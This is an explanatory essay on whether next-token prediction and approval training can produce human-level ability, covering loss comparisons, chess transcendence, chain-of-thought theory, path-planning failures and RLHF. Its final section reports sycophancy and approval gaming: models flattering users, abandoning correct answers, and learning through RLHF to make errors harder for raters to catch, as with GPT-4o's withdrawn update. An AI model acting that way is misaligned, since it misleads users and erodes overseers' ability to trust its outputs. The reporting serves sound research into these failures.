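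A model can have a lower loss than humans without having human-level ability. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that people write more coherently than GPT-2, although they are worse at predicting the next token. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, not probabilities for all the plausible ones, and many features that improve those probabilities have no effect on whether the text makes sense. Suppose that a model saves 0.05 bits on every token relative to a person because it knows more names and house styles, but loses 3 bits on the one token in a thousand that requires reasoning. Over a thousand tokens it saves 50 bits and loses 3, so its average loss is much lower than the person's even though it can't do the reasoning.

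Liu's figures suggest that GPT-4 had already passed Branwen's benchmark of 0.7 bits per character. The formula behind them puts the entropy of text at 1.69 nats per token, and GPT-4's loss is 0.14 nats higher, at 1.83 nats per token, or about 0.59 bits per character. A model at 0.7 bits per character would be about half a nat per token above the entropy, and an ideal judge could spot it in five tokens. The estimates are based on different text and tokens, which converting the units doesn't correct for, but a model's writing would clearly still be distinguishable from a person's at a loss of 0.7.

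None of this refutes premise 2 of the training-objective argument, which is about the lowest possible loss, not human loss. But it does mean that premise 3 can't use human loss as a convenient milestone. Branwen's strongest claim is also unaffected, because it is about a model that predicts as well as a person on *every* string. Such a model couldn't use its knowledge of names to make up for a failure to reason. Shlegeris and colleagues measured averages over ordinary web text, and they accept that people can beat any model on passages written for that purpose.

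Predicting what someone wrote also differs from predicting as people do. *Predict the Next Word* (Ilia, 2024) tested GPT-2, ChatGPT and the open model BLOOM on passages for which many English speakers had each supplied a next word. All three models reproduced the variety of people's answers rather badly. These models are now old, but the result shows why loss on written text does not directly measure how closely a model's predictions resemble people's.

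### Whether the objective has a human ceiling

In a 2023 essay, Yudkowsky argues against the common assumption that a model trained to imitate human text can at best equal the people who wrote it. One of his examples is the results section of a scientific paper. The scientists only had to run the experiment and write down what happened, while a model that predicts the numbers well has to have learned something about how such experiments turn out. Another is a list in which each text follows its hash, a code that is easy to calculate from the text but very hard to reverse, so a model would have to reverse the hash to predict the text.

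The examples show that a model can still benefit from better prediction after it has matched the writer. They do not support Yudkowsky's further claim that a language model's task is harder than being human. A brain also predicts what the eyes and ears will register next, and with unlimited resources that task is as demanding as predicting the web. A physicist at a particle accelerator, for example, has to predict what a detector will show after billions of collisions. People do not perform their task perfectly, so it makes little sense to compare them with a language model that performs its own perfectly. Comparing people and models on a particular task does not rank them overall. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number, which no person can remember, but it can't do most of what people do.

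Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that being human is not enough to do well at a model's task. The token-guessing experiments support this. But we can infer little about what a limited system will learn from the ideal solution to its task. For example, some people spend years trying to predict lottery numbers, and we can infer almost nothing about their minds from the difficulty of that task.

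A model has a fixed number of parameters and a fixed amount of computing per token, and training tends to use them where they lower the loss most. If someone types four nonsense words, a vast intelligence that had studied the writer's whole life might give the fourth word a probability of 20%. A real model would need a great many parameters and a lot of computing to do the same, and would save only a few bits. Mistakes that follow a simple rule take less to predict. A child who writes "goed" has applied the rule for regular verbs to an irregular one, and the easiest way to predict the word may be to apply the same rule. Limited resources can therefore push a model towards human methods on some passages and away from them on others.

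*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) puts resource limits into the mathematics. Consider all the programs P that predict some data X and run within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(X)\right]$$

which is the length of the program in bits plus its expected loss on the data. The length of the chosen program measures how much structure a learner with that much computing can find. The paper calls this quantity epiplexity. The loss that remains measures what looks random to such a learner, whether or not it really is.

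One experiment in the paper uses rows of cells that are either on or off. A short fixed rule calculates each row from the one above it, so only the first row is random. With rule 15, a language model's loss soon levelled off because there was little to learn. With rule 30, the model made no progress, although that rule is just as short. With rule 54, the loss kept falling as the model used more computing.

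Rule 30, like the list of hashes, produces data that are easy to generate but too hard to predict, so training on them teaches the model nothing. Rule 54 is a better case for Yudkowsky, because the rule fits in eight bits but the model could keep finding structure in the data it generated. Similarly, the paper notes that the rules of chess are short, yet a program that learns by playing against itself ends up with megabytes of knowledge about openings and tactics. According to the paper, the idea that a predictor can only learn to match the process behind its data is an apparent paradox that arises when one ignores limits on computing. Text can therefore teach a model more than its authors put into it, but only where the model is able to learn the patterns.

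### Predicting what people get wrong

Web text has limits, and predicting it better means reproducing them. Suppose a model has worked out a cure for tinnitus from thousands of scattered papers, and a user types "The cure for tinnitus is". On today's web, those words usually come before an advertisement for a supplement or an admission that no cure exists. A base model that answered with the real cure would be giving a high probability to a sentence that almost nobody has written, and its loss would rise.

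A cleverer prompt may not get the model to produce a cure that nobody has found yet. If the user types the opening of a medical textbook from 2050, the model predicts what follows such an opening in text from the 2020s, which is usually fiction or a discussion of how to write prompts. Training the model on questions and answers changes the kind of text it predicts, but the people who wrote the sample answers did not know the cure either.

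Early in training, the changes that improve a model's predictions mostly also make its answers more accurate. Learning which city is the capital of France does both. Once the model has learned the facts that most writers agree on, more and more of the remaining improvement in prediction comes from knowing what different writers believe and which mistakes they will make, such as writing that 17 × 24 is 398 instead of 408. At the lowest possible loss, a model would give each common mistake the same probability that people have of making it.

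Even such a model might not know exactly what the writers were thinking. Many accounts of why people wrote something can fit the same text, and a model that only reads cannot run an experiment to decide between them. It can at best divide its probability among them. This weakens the idea that predicting text means recovering whatever caused it, although we still don't know how much of human thought the available text determines.

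All of this restricts what a faithful predictor writes, but a model may know more than it writes. nost writes that a large part of the task is working out which capabilities not to reveal at a given point, because the writer whose text the model is predicting may lack them. Testing a model with prompts can therefore underestimate what it has learned. When OpenAI tested GPT-3 with solved examples in the prompt, it did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller whose parameters researchers had adjusted for each task. That left open whether GPT-3 knew much more than its answers showed or whether the extra size had added little. In a later note, nost mentions a way of tuning the prompt automatically that made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size, so the GPT models apparently had knowledge that ordinary prompts had failed to bring out.

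### Doing better than the people in the data

A model can sometimes produce better work than its data contain after a small change in how it picks tokens. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a perfectly trained model cannot do this if it picks each token with the probability that it predicts. If several players contribute equally to the data and all face the same positions, the model plays like their average, which can't be better than the best player.

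A model trained to predict human players' moves can play better than they do when its temperature is lowered. Temperature controls how strongly a model favors its most probable tokens, and near zero the model almost always picks the top one. This works like a majority vote among the players. Suppose that each of ten players finds the best move 60% of the time and otherwise makes one of several different mistakes. A model that reproduces their move frequencies also finds the best move 60% of the time. A model that always picks its most probable move finds it every time, because no single mistake is as common as the best move.

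Zhang and colleagues tested this with small transformers trained on chess games from the website Lichess. The training data gave only the moves and result of each game as text, without the board or the rules, and the models got no reward for good moves. They trained three separate models, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

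At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think that a player rated 1000 is a bit like a player rated 1500 who blunders at random, so a vote removes the blunders. They don't think a player rated 1500 is similarly a stronger player who blunders at random. In common positions, the stronger groups varied less in their choice of move, which fits this explanation. A low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions.

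This is a clear counterexample to the claim that human ability is a general ceiling, but it shows only a modest kind of superiority. A vote removes mistakes that players make independently. It can't produce a move that few of them would consider, and it makes matters worse when most people share the same mistake, such as believing in a popular but false remedy. Zhang and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of "novel abstract reasoning".

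In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for ways a model could outperform the experts it learns from. They invented facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who were each right about some facts and wrong about others, and trained GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. The experts' mistakes were independent by design, so each false answer was much rarer than the true one.

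When experts share a misconception, the model can still beat each of them if people write mostly about what they know. A lawyer comments on contracts more often than a cryptographer does, so most of the text about contracts comes from someone who understands them. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues show that this requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

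where r is how well an expert does on question x, and g is how likely it is that a text about x comes from that expert. On average, in other words, the expert who knows more about a question must also write more about it. In the simulations the model could reach high accuracy even when each expert knew only a small part of the facts, provided that there were enough experts and that they mostly kept to their own subjects.

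The case closest to reasoning involves questions that none of the experts can answer. Suppose one expert knows which town a bridge is in, and another knows who is mayor of that town. Neither can name the mayor of the town with the bridge, but a model that has learned from both could combine the two facts. Voting among the experts would not help, because none of them has an answer. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model may learn to combine facts if it favours simple solutions and if a general way of joining two facts is simpler than memorising every combination. This argument rests on an assumption about how networks learn that the loss does not guarantee.

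## Whether training finds the solution that the objective rewards

Even if a general way of combining facts would give a model the lowest loss, training may never find it. Premise 3 of the training-objective argument is that training brings models close enough to that loss. This premise can fail in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy: the network may be unable to compute the answer, training may settle on a shortcut even though the network could compute the answer, or the model may predict human text well but make mistakes when it continues text it wrote itself.

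### What a network can compute in a single pass

A transformer is a stack of layers, and developers fix the number when they design it. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs the result of a whole layer has to wait for the next one. A network with 50 layers can therefore do at most 50 rounds of calculation, one after another, for each token, however hard that token is to predict. Some long calculations fit within this limit. For example, a network can add 64 numbers in six rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. For many other calculations, computer scientists know of no such shortcut.

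A chain of thought lifts this limit, because writing 1,000 tokens before the answer gives the model 1,000 more passes.

A very simple predictor shows how much difference this makes. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and writes 1 if the total reaches a threshold, and otherwise 0. No choice of weights lets it tell in one step whether exactly one of two bits, *a* and *b*, is 1. With one intermediate token, *c*, it can:

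- write *c* = 1 if *a* + *b* is at least 2
- then write 1 as the answer if *a* + *b* − 2*c* is at least 1

If both bits are 1, *c* is 1 and the total falls to zero, so the answer is 0, as it should be.

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) extended this to any function a computer can calculate efficiently. A simple predictor of this kind learns to approximate any such function, given a suitable set of training texts. The proof breaks the calculation into threshold units and writes each unit's output as a token. Each token is then a simple function of the tokens before it, and standard algorithms can learn such functions from examples.

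This requires the training texts to contain the intermediate steps. Malach calls the number of steps a task needs its length complexity, and shows that a learner can trade it against other kinds of complexity. One example is parity, the task of deciding whether a hidden selection of *n* bits contains an odd number of ones. A predictor that can combine *k* bits at once needs about *n*/*k* intermediate tokens, but the resources required to learn it grow exponentially with *k*.

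He also trained a plain network, without a transformer's attention mechanism, to multiply four-digit numbers, using texts that spelled out every step of long multiplication. The network got 96.9% of new products exactly right, while GPT-4, which had no such special training, got 5.3%. GPT-4 was by far the more sophisticated network, so most of the difference came from the training data.

Malach's construction allows different weights at each position in the text, whereas a language model applies the same parameters at every step. Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026) removed this weakness in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*. They proved that one artificial neuron, repeatedly fed its own output, can simulate any computation whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, provided a simple program first arranges the input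 suitably.

However, the neuron's weights depend only on how far back a value is. If step 5 uses the value from step 2 with a weight of 0.3, then the neuron multiplies the value three places back by 0.3 at every step. Magen and colleagues avoid clashes by choosing steps so that no two pairs are the same distance apart. Steps 1, 2, 5 and 7 have this property, because the gaps between them are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The neuron outputs zero at all the other steps. This spacing makes the sequence long, and simulating a circuit of 100 units takes on the order of 10,000 steps.

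An efficient algorithm can learn such a neuron from complete records of its steps. Magen and colleagues recorded the intermediate values inside an image-recognition network for 4,000 pictures and trained a single neuron on the records. The neuron agreed with the network on more than 99% of new pictures. But they also proved that no efficient algorithm can learn these neurons in general from the final answers alone, assuming that some easily calculated functions, like the hashes in Yudkowsky's example, are infeasible to reverse.

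These theorems show that next-token prediction is not too simple an objective to produce reasoning. They are much weaker evidence about training on human text, because such text rarely records every step of the reasoning. A published proof leaves out the failed attempts, and a chess column gives the move without the lines the player rejected. Malach suggests that if some program amounts to artificial general intelligence, next-token training could in theory produce it from the right data. But the data would have to record the program's intermediate steps, so either someone would already need to have the program, or people would have to write down their own thinking in comparable detail.

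### A task on which training learns the wrong rule

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task that is easy to solve but that next-token training fails to teach. The model reads a list of one-way links between numbered points, then a start and a goal, and has to write the path between them. Several branches lead out from the start and never meet or split. A small example looks like this:

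- Links, in random order: 2→8, 7→3, 9→4, 5→2, 3→9, 7→5
- Start: 7. Goal: 8
- Answer: 7, 5, 2, 8

From the start, the model can't tell whether to go to 3 or 5 without following a branch to its end. Working back from the goal is much easier, because only 2 leads to 8, only 5 leads to 2, and only 7 leads to 5.

During training, however, the model is given the correct earlier points when it predicts each point of the answer, which is called teacher forcing. To predict the 2, it is given "7, 5" and only has to find the link that begins with 5. The same rule then gives 8. This rule predicts every point except the first one after the start, without using the goal. The rule is so simple that the model learns it quickly. After that, the later points add almost nothing to the loss, and the model can learn to look ahead only from the first choice.

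The model can learn little from that one choice. To get it right by working backwards, the model has to carry out several steps in a row, and a mistake in any of them makes the result wrong. Suppose there are five steps and ten candidate operations for each. Only one of the 100,000 combinations is right, and the others do about as well as guessing, so nothing in training indicates that a combination is nearly right. Bachmann and Nagarajan make this argument under stated assumptions. It fails, for example, if the network is inclined to repeat the same operation at every step, since there are then only ten candidates to try.

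The researchers trained three networks on 200,000 graphs each: a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent network. On new graphs of the same shape, all three found the path about half the time with two branches, a fifth of the time with five and a tenth with ten, which is the same result as guessing the first step. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models followed that branch to its end more than 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

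Two changes to the training removed the failure in many cases. The first had the model write the path backwards, from goal to start, so that each point follows from the last by a single link. The second, called teacherless training, replaced the earlier points of the answer with a dummy token, so the model could not copy from them and had to work out the whole path from the list of links. The table gives the percentage of new graphs that GPT-2 Large solved. Path lengths include the start.

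| Branches and length | Standard training | Path written backwards | Earlier points hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 branches of 5 points | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 branches of 5 points | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 branches of 5 points | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 2 branches of 20 points | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 20 branches of 5 points | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

With the earlier points hidden, GPT-2 Large first learned to predict the points nearest the goal, which suggests that it found the backward solution without being shown it. But this kind of training is hard. The small transformer learned to solve only the easiest graph, and Mamba didn't learn to solve any of them.

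The experiment is a counterexample to premise 3. An ideal predictor would find every path and have no loss on the answer, while a model that guesses between two branches has an average loss of at least 1 bit per new graph. Premise 2 therefore holds here, but training still doesn't reach the solution that the loss rewards. More graphs of the same kind would not obviously help, because the copying rule fits the later points of every such graph.

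Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say that they do not know whether this failure extends to everyday writing. They suspect that it affects stories. If a character turns out on the last page to have been a double agent, the author had to decide that before writing the first chapter. A model in training can predict the ending from the chapters it has just read, much as it copies the next link, and may never learn to plan the ending in advance. Similarly, training on Sutskever's detective novel may teach a model to deduce the culprit from the clues without teaching it to choose the culprit first, as writing such a novel requires. Nobody has tested this conjecture on novels.

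### Predicting further ahead

One remedy is multi-token prediction, in which the model predicts the next several tokens from the same internal state and training penalises errors in all of them. In the small example, the state that has to choose between 3 and 5 also has to predict the 2 and the 8 that follow. The 8 is given as the goal, and the 2 is one step back from it. Training therefore rewards each step of the backward solution separately, before the model is shown the first step of the correct answer.

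*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that multi-token prediction solves the path task where next-token prediction fails. The paper also describes a tree-shaped variant in which knowing the previous point isn't enough to predict the next one, so the copying rule doesn't work. On this variant, models trained on next-token prediction began to learn to plan, although multi-token prediction still did better. The copying rule therefore explains much of the original failure but not all of it.

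The same problem can arise without any puzzle to solve. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) considers a model that has to name two siblings and then their parent. The simplest method is to choose the parent first and then pick two of the children. But in training, the model is given the siblings before it predicts the parent, so predicting the parent doesn't teach it to plan ahead. Instead, it learns which sibling tends to follow which, and for a parent with ten children that means learning 90 ordered pairs instead of ten links between parent and child.

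Multi-token prediction also introduces an error of its own. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a tiny model on two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. The model learned only the steps that occur in the data when it was trained to predict one step ahead. When it also had to predict two steps ahead, it began to favor A→D, which never occurs, because C and D both lead to E and the model started to treat them alike. To fix this, they tie the predictions to the internal states that the model passes through on the way.

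Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) go further in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. Their model still predicts the next token, but a small extra network also learns to predict the model's next internal state from the current state and the next token. This pushes the model to keep a summary of the text so far that is enough to work out what follows. The model solved close to 100% of graphs on three versions of the path task, while multi-token prediction solved fewer on at least some of those versions.

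Another test was a number puzzle in which the model has to reach a target such as 24 by combining 90, 8, 20 and 50 with arithmetic. Ordinary next-token training solved 33% of puzzles, multi-token prediction up to 57% and the new method up to 59%. Most failures were in the last line, where the model wrote a false equation whose stated result matched the target. The model had apparently chosen the early steps without checking whether they led to the target.

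The advantage nearly disappears on ordinary language, where plain next-token prediction does not fail dramatically as it does on graphs. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and tested them on standard multiple-choice tests. The best version averaged 59.2%, against 58.8% for plain next-token prediction, and was slightly worse at predicting the next token. Tasks like path-finding may be rare in these tests, or larger models may be needed to show a benefit.

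Next-token training alone may teach models to look ahead to some extent. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers could predict tokens two or three places ahead from the internal state of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. These results don't prove that the model plans, although the survey presents them as proof. After "the United States of", the next few words are easy to predict, and the internal state can contain information about them even if the model hasn't weighed any alternatives. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), a similar study found little information about later tokens in small models and a modest amount in larger ones.

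### When worked solutions are rare

Training on checked outcomes is another way to get a model past a shortcut. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies why this works when human text contains some good worked solutions, but not many. The task was again parity, this time of all 50 bits in the input. Some training texts contained only the bits and the answer. Others also contained the parity of the bits so far after each bit, so the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 were followed by 1, 1, 0, 1, with the answer last.

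When a quarter of the training texts were worked solutions, a transformer trained on next-token prediction to find the parity of 50 bits (whether the number of 1s is odd or even) still did no better than chance after more than 12 million examples. The network was large enough, since even a shallow transformer can represent parity. Next-token training did eventually succeed with only 11 or 12 bits, but learning to answer in one step for 50 bits would have taken an impractical number of examples.

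Yet the model had learned the method. When it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, it wrote a worked solution a quarter of the time and got it right. The rest of the time it gave a short answer, which was right half the time. If *p* is the share of worked solutions, its accuracy is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

or 62.5% for a quarter. But when it always picked the most probable token, it never got as far as a worked solution and scored 50%.

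In the experiments, worked solutions had to make up about a third of the texts before the model used them by default. If 25 of 100 texts that start with the same bits are worked solutions, all 25 continue with the same first token. The short answers are hard to predict, so the model gives that token a probability of about half in the other 75 texts. After that token, about 37 texts stop and 25 go on, so stopping is more probable. The two groups are equal in size when a third of the texts are worked solutions. Picking the most probable token improved the chess models in *Transcendence*, but it does harm here because the best method is in the minority.

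Reinforcement learning on checked answers roughly doubles the ratio of worked solutions to guesses each round, because nearly all the worked solutions pass the check but only half of the guesses do. The share of worked solutions rises from 25 in 100 to 40 in 100 after one round, which is past the threshold. If only one text in a thousand were a worked solution, the same reasoning gives nine rounds to pass it. Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified model, and in their transformer experiments accuracy rose from 50% to 100% almost at once. The answers also grew from one token to 50, and the same process may explain why R1-Zero's answers grew longer as DeepSeek trained it.

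In this account, reinforcement learning on outcomes brings out a method that the model already learned from text. This training could fail if it began before the model had learned enough from the worked examples. Tsilivis and colleagues assume that web text contains correct, detailed solutions even for hard tasks. Their analysis gives no reason to expect the same rapid progress on tasks for which nobody has written such solutions.

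### Whether errors compound

A model writes its answer by continuing from its own tokens, and some of them may be wrong. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models as a route to human-level intelligence, argues that errors must therefore pile up. If each token has a probability *ε* of being wrong, an answer of *n* tokens is free of errors with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

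If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that a sequence contains no errors is 0.99^100, or about 37%, for 100 tokens and 13% for 200. For 1,000 tokens, which is short for a chain of thought, it is less than one in 20,000.

The formula is correct if every token has the same chance of being wrong regardless of the others, and if one wrong token ruins the answer for good. Neither assumption fits language models well. A token that differs from a reference answer may just be another way to say the same thing, and real errors tend to cluster. Suppose a model averages one error per 100-token answer, but it misreads one question in ten and makes all its errors in those answers, ten in each. Then 90% of its answers have no errors, although the error rate per token is still 1%.

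The path task is an extreme case. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first step, a small transformer completed paths of up to 40 points with hardly any loss of accuracy. Without that step it went wrong immediately, so the failure came from one wrong choice rather than from small errors accumulating along the path.

Errors can also be corrected if something detects them. If each step of a ten-step solution has a 90% chance of being right, the whole solution is right about 35% of the time. If a perfect checker examines every step and allows one independent second attempt, each step fails only 1% of the time and the whole solution is right about 90% of the time. Models can do some of this checking and correcting in a chain of thought, because a mistake they have written down is part of the input for what they write next. Pretraining gives them limited practice at it, since the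 earlier text they predict from doesn't include their own mistakes. In reinforcement learning, they train on their own output, including its mistakes.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that checking and backtracking can help a model that has learned a good plan but executes it badly, but not one that never learned to plan. This claim is too strong for their own task. If a checker detected that a path led to the wrong destination, the model could try each branch in turn, and with five branches it would need at most five attempts. But with ten such choices in a row and feedback only at the end, this trial and error could take almost 10 million attempts.

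LeCun's argument therefore does not set a general limit on the length of correct answers. It implies that a model can give long correct answers only if its error rate falls as answers get longer, or if it finds and repairs its mistakes faster than it makes new ones.

### Objective, data and architecture

The fixed number of layers is a limit of the architecture, whatever the training rewards. Chain of thought removes this limit only for models that have learned to write useful steps, which depends mainly on the training data. The failure on parity also comes from the data, because the same network with the same objective succeeds when worked solutions are common enough. Errors compound because of the way models generate text, and this can happen however a model was trained.

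It is harder to tell what causes the failure on the path task. Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the objective, because transformers and Mamba both fail at the task but can learn to write the path in reverse. But reversing the path changes only the data, and the model is still trained on next-token prediction. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) reports that other transformer designs can solve the task, which it calls an extreme case. The failure requires an objective that reveals earlier parts of the answer, data that put the hard decision first, and a network that learns to copy more easily than to look ahead. A model that is allowed to write a chain of thought can avoid the failure by working back from the goal before it answers, provided that it has learned to do so.

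Premise 3 is therefore false as a general rule, but it can be true of a particular ability if the training text shows enough of the steps or a later stage of training rewards the right outcome. A low average loss doesn't show which abilities these are, because a model can predict nearly every token of a path correctly without having learned where the path leads.

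## What changes when people judge the output

Human ratings seem to address this problem, because a rater can look at a whole path and reject one that ends in the wrong place. But ratings also change what training favors, from the likely continuation in pretraining to the answer a rater approves of in preference training, and either can be incorrect.

For most questions, the likely answer, the approved answer and the correct answer are the same, as with "Paris" for the capital of France. They can differ when a question has a popular wrong answer, such as "What is the largest desert in the world?" Geographers define deserts by how little rain or snow falls on them, so the correct answer is Antarctica, which covers about 14 million square kilometres. Many people write "the Sahara", which covers about 9 million, so that may be the more likely continuation for a base model.

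If the question is which desert is the largest, a rater who looks it up will approve of "Antarctica", which is correct but not the most likely answer. A rater who thinks it's the Sahara and doesn't check will mark "Antarctica" as a mistake and prefer a fluent but incorrect paragraph about sand dunes. Even this second rater may not approve of the most likely answer to other questions. On some forums the most likely reply is "Google it", which hardly any rater wants from an assistant.

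### When approval rewards competence

The approval version of the training-objective argument is plausible if raters notice when an ability is missing. The following example, with invented numbers, shows what happens when they often don't. In the example, raters approve every right answer and every wrong answer whose error they miss.

| | Answers that are right | Errors that raters catch | Answers that raters approve |
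|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 80% | 76% |
| Model B | 60% | 30% | 88% |

Raters reject only the wrong answers they catch. Model A gets 30% of its answers wrong and raters catch 80% of those, so they reject 24% of all its answers. Model B gets 40% wrong, but raters catch only 30% of those, so they reject 12%. Model B therefore gets higher approval, although it is wrong more often.

The ranking reverses because B's errors are harder to spot than A's. If raters were merely careless and caught only 30% of each model's errors, A would still rank higher, with 91% approval to B's 88%.

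Now suppose that a developer trains model A for approval. The model can reach 88% approval by making half as many errors, or by making the same number and getting raters to catch 40% of them instead of 80%. Both changes receive the same reward, so training will favor whichever is easier to learn. Approval selects for competence if raters catch every error, since only the first change then helps, but if they catch none, a wrong answer gets as much reward as a right one.

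A model may need some ability to make its errors hard to spot, since it has to write what readers find plausible and avoid what they tend to check. Training on approval could therefore favor a human ability, but that ability might be persuasion rather than the arithmetic the task was meant to require.

### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested. Sycophancy means seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. When the researchers responded to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

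These assistants are now obsolete, but the study also examined the kind of human ratings used to train such models. For 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic, GPT-4 labelled 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. They also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal, and no single feature changed an answer's chances of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

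Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one they prepared a persuasive answer that agreed with it and an answer that corrected it and explained why. They made the test deliberately hard by using the best of 4,096 attempts at each agreeing answer. The reward model used to train Claude 2 usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers who couldn't look anything up also preferred the correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to someone else's misconception, so wanting their own view confirmed can't fully explain their mistakes.

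*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well raters judged a model's answers before and after it was trained for approval. The accuracy of the answers hardly changed, but raters approved more of them and made more mistakes in judging them. For questions about a long passage, the study used two reward models, one fitted to judgements on that task and one to general preferences. It used a third reward for programs.

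| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

In the first column, raters caught 59% of errors before training and only 35% after it, which is the second route in the invented example. They chose between two answers, so guessing at random would have given an error rate of 50%, lower than their rate after training. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and raters had only three minutes per question or ten per program. Experts with more time would presumably catch more errors.

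OpenAI had a similar experience with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

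Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's other tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. It had no test for sycophancy at that stage. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to refine its training methods. The update combined several changes, so we can't tell from this case how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. But the case shows that users can approve of a model with a fault that its developer considers serious enough to withdraw it.

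### Where sycophancy comes from

These cases left open whether preference training creates sycophancy or strengthens what is already there. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived when training for approval makes it worse. If preference training struck the best possible balance between reward and the penalty for drift, the result for each prompt would be

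$$p_{\text{new}}(\text{answer}) = \frac{p_{\text{start}}(\text{answer})\; e^{\,r/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *r* is the answer's reward, *β* is the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. If *β* is 0.5 and agreement earns 1 more than correction, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the model ends up agreeing 65% of the time. If correction earns 1 more, it agrees only 3% of the time.

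Whether selecting for approval makes answers more or less sycophantic depends on the reward model. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they generated more answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, which were the majority.

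Hiring more raters may not solve this, because their mistakes may not cancel out in a vote as the chess players' independent blunders do. Raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that quality control based on agreement between raters will not remove it. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs up or thumbs down, because they may reward an answer for matching their misconception.

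Other recent work suggests that raters are not the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models, SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. They tested each model for giving up correct answers, agreeing with opinions and flattering the user in personal advice. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training.

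However, other language models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had already been through preference training, so Yang and colleagues could not rule out that raters' preferences had influenced the data. They also found that, in the preference data of all three models, the chosen answers were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones, as measured from the models' internal states. But most of the models' sycophancy was present before they trained on these ratings.

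In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain part of the disagreement by separating two behaviors. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. When a prompt included someone's claim about the answer, base models already gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's. Later training mostly kept this order. Ten comparisons between kinds of claim came out the same way in 196 of 200 cases.

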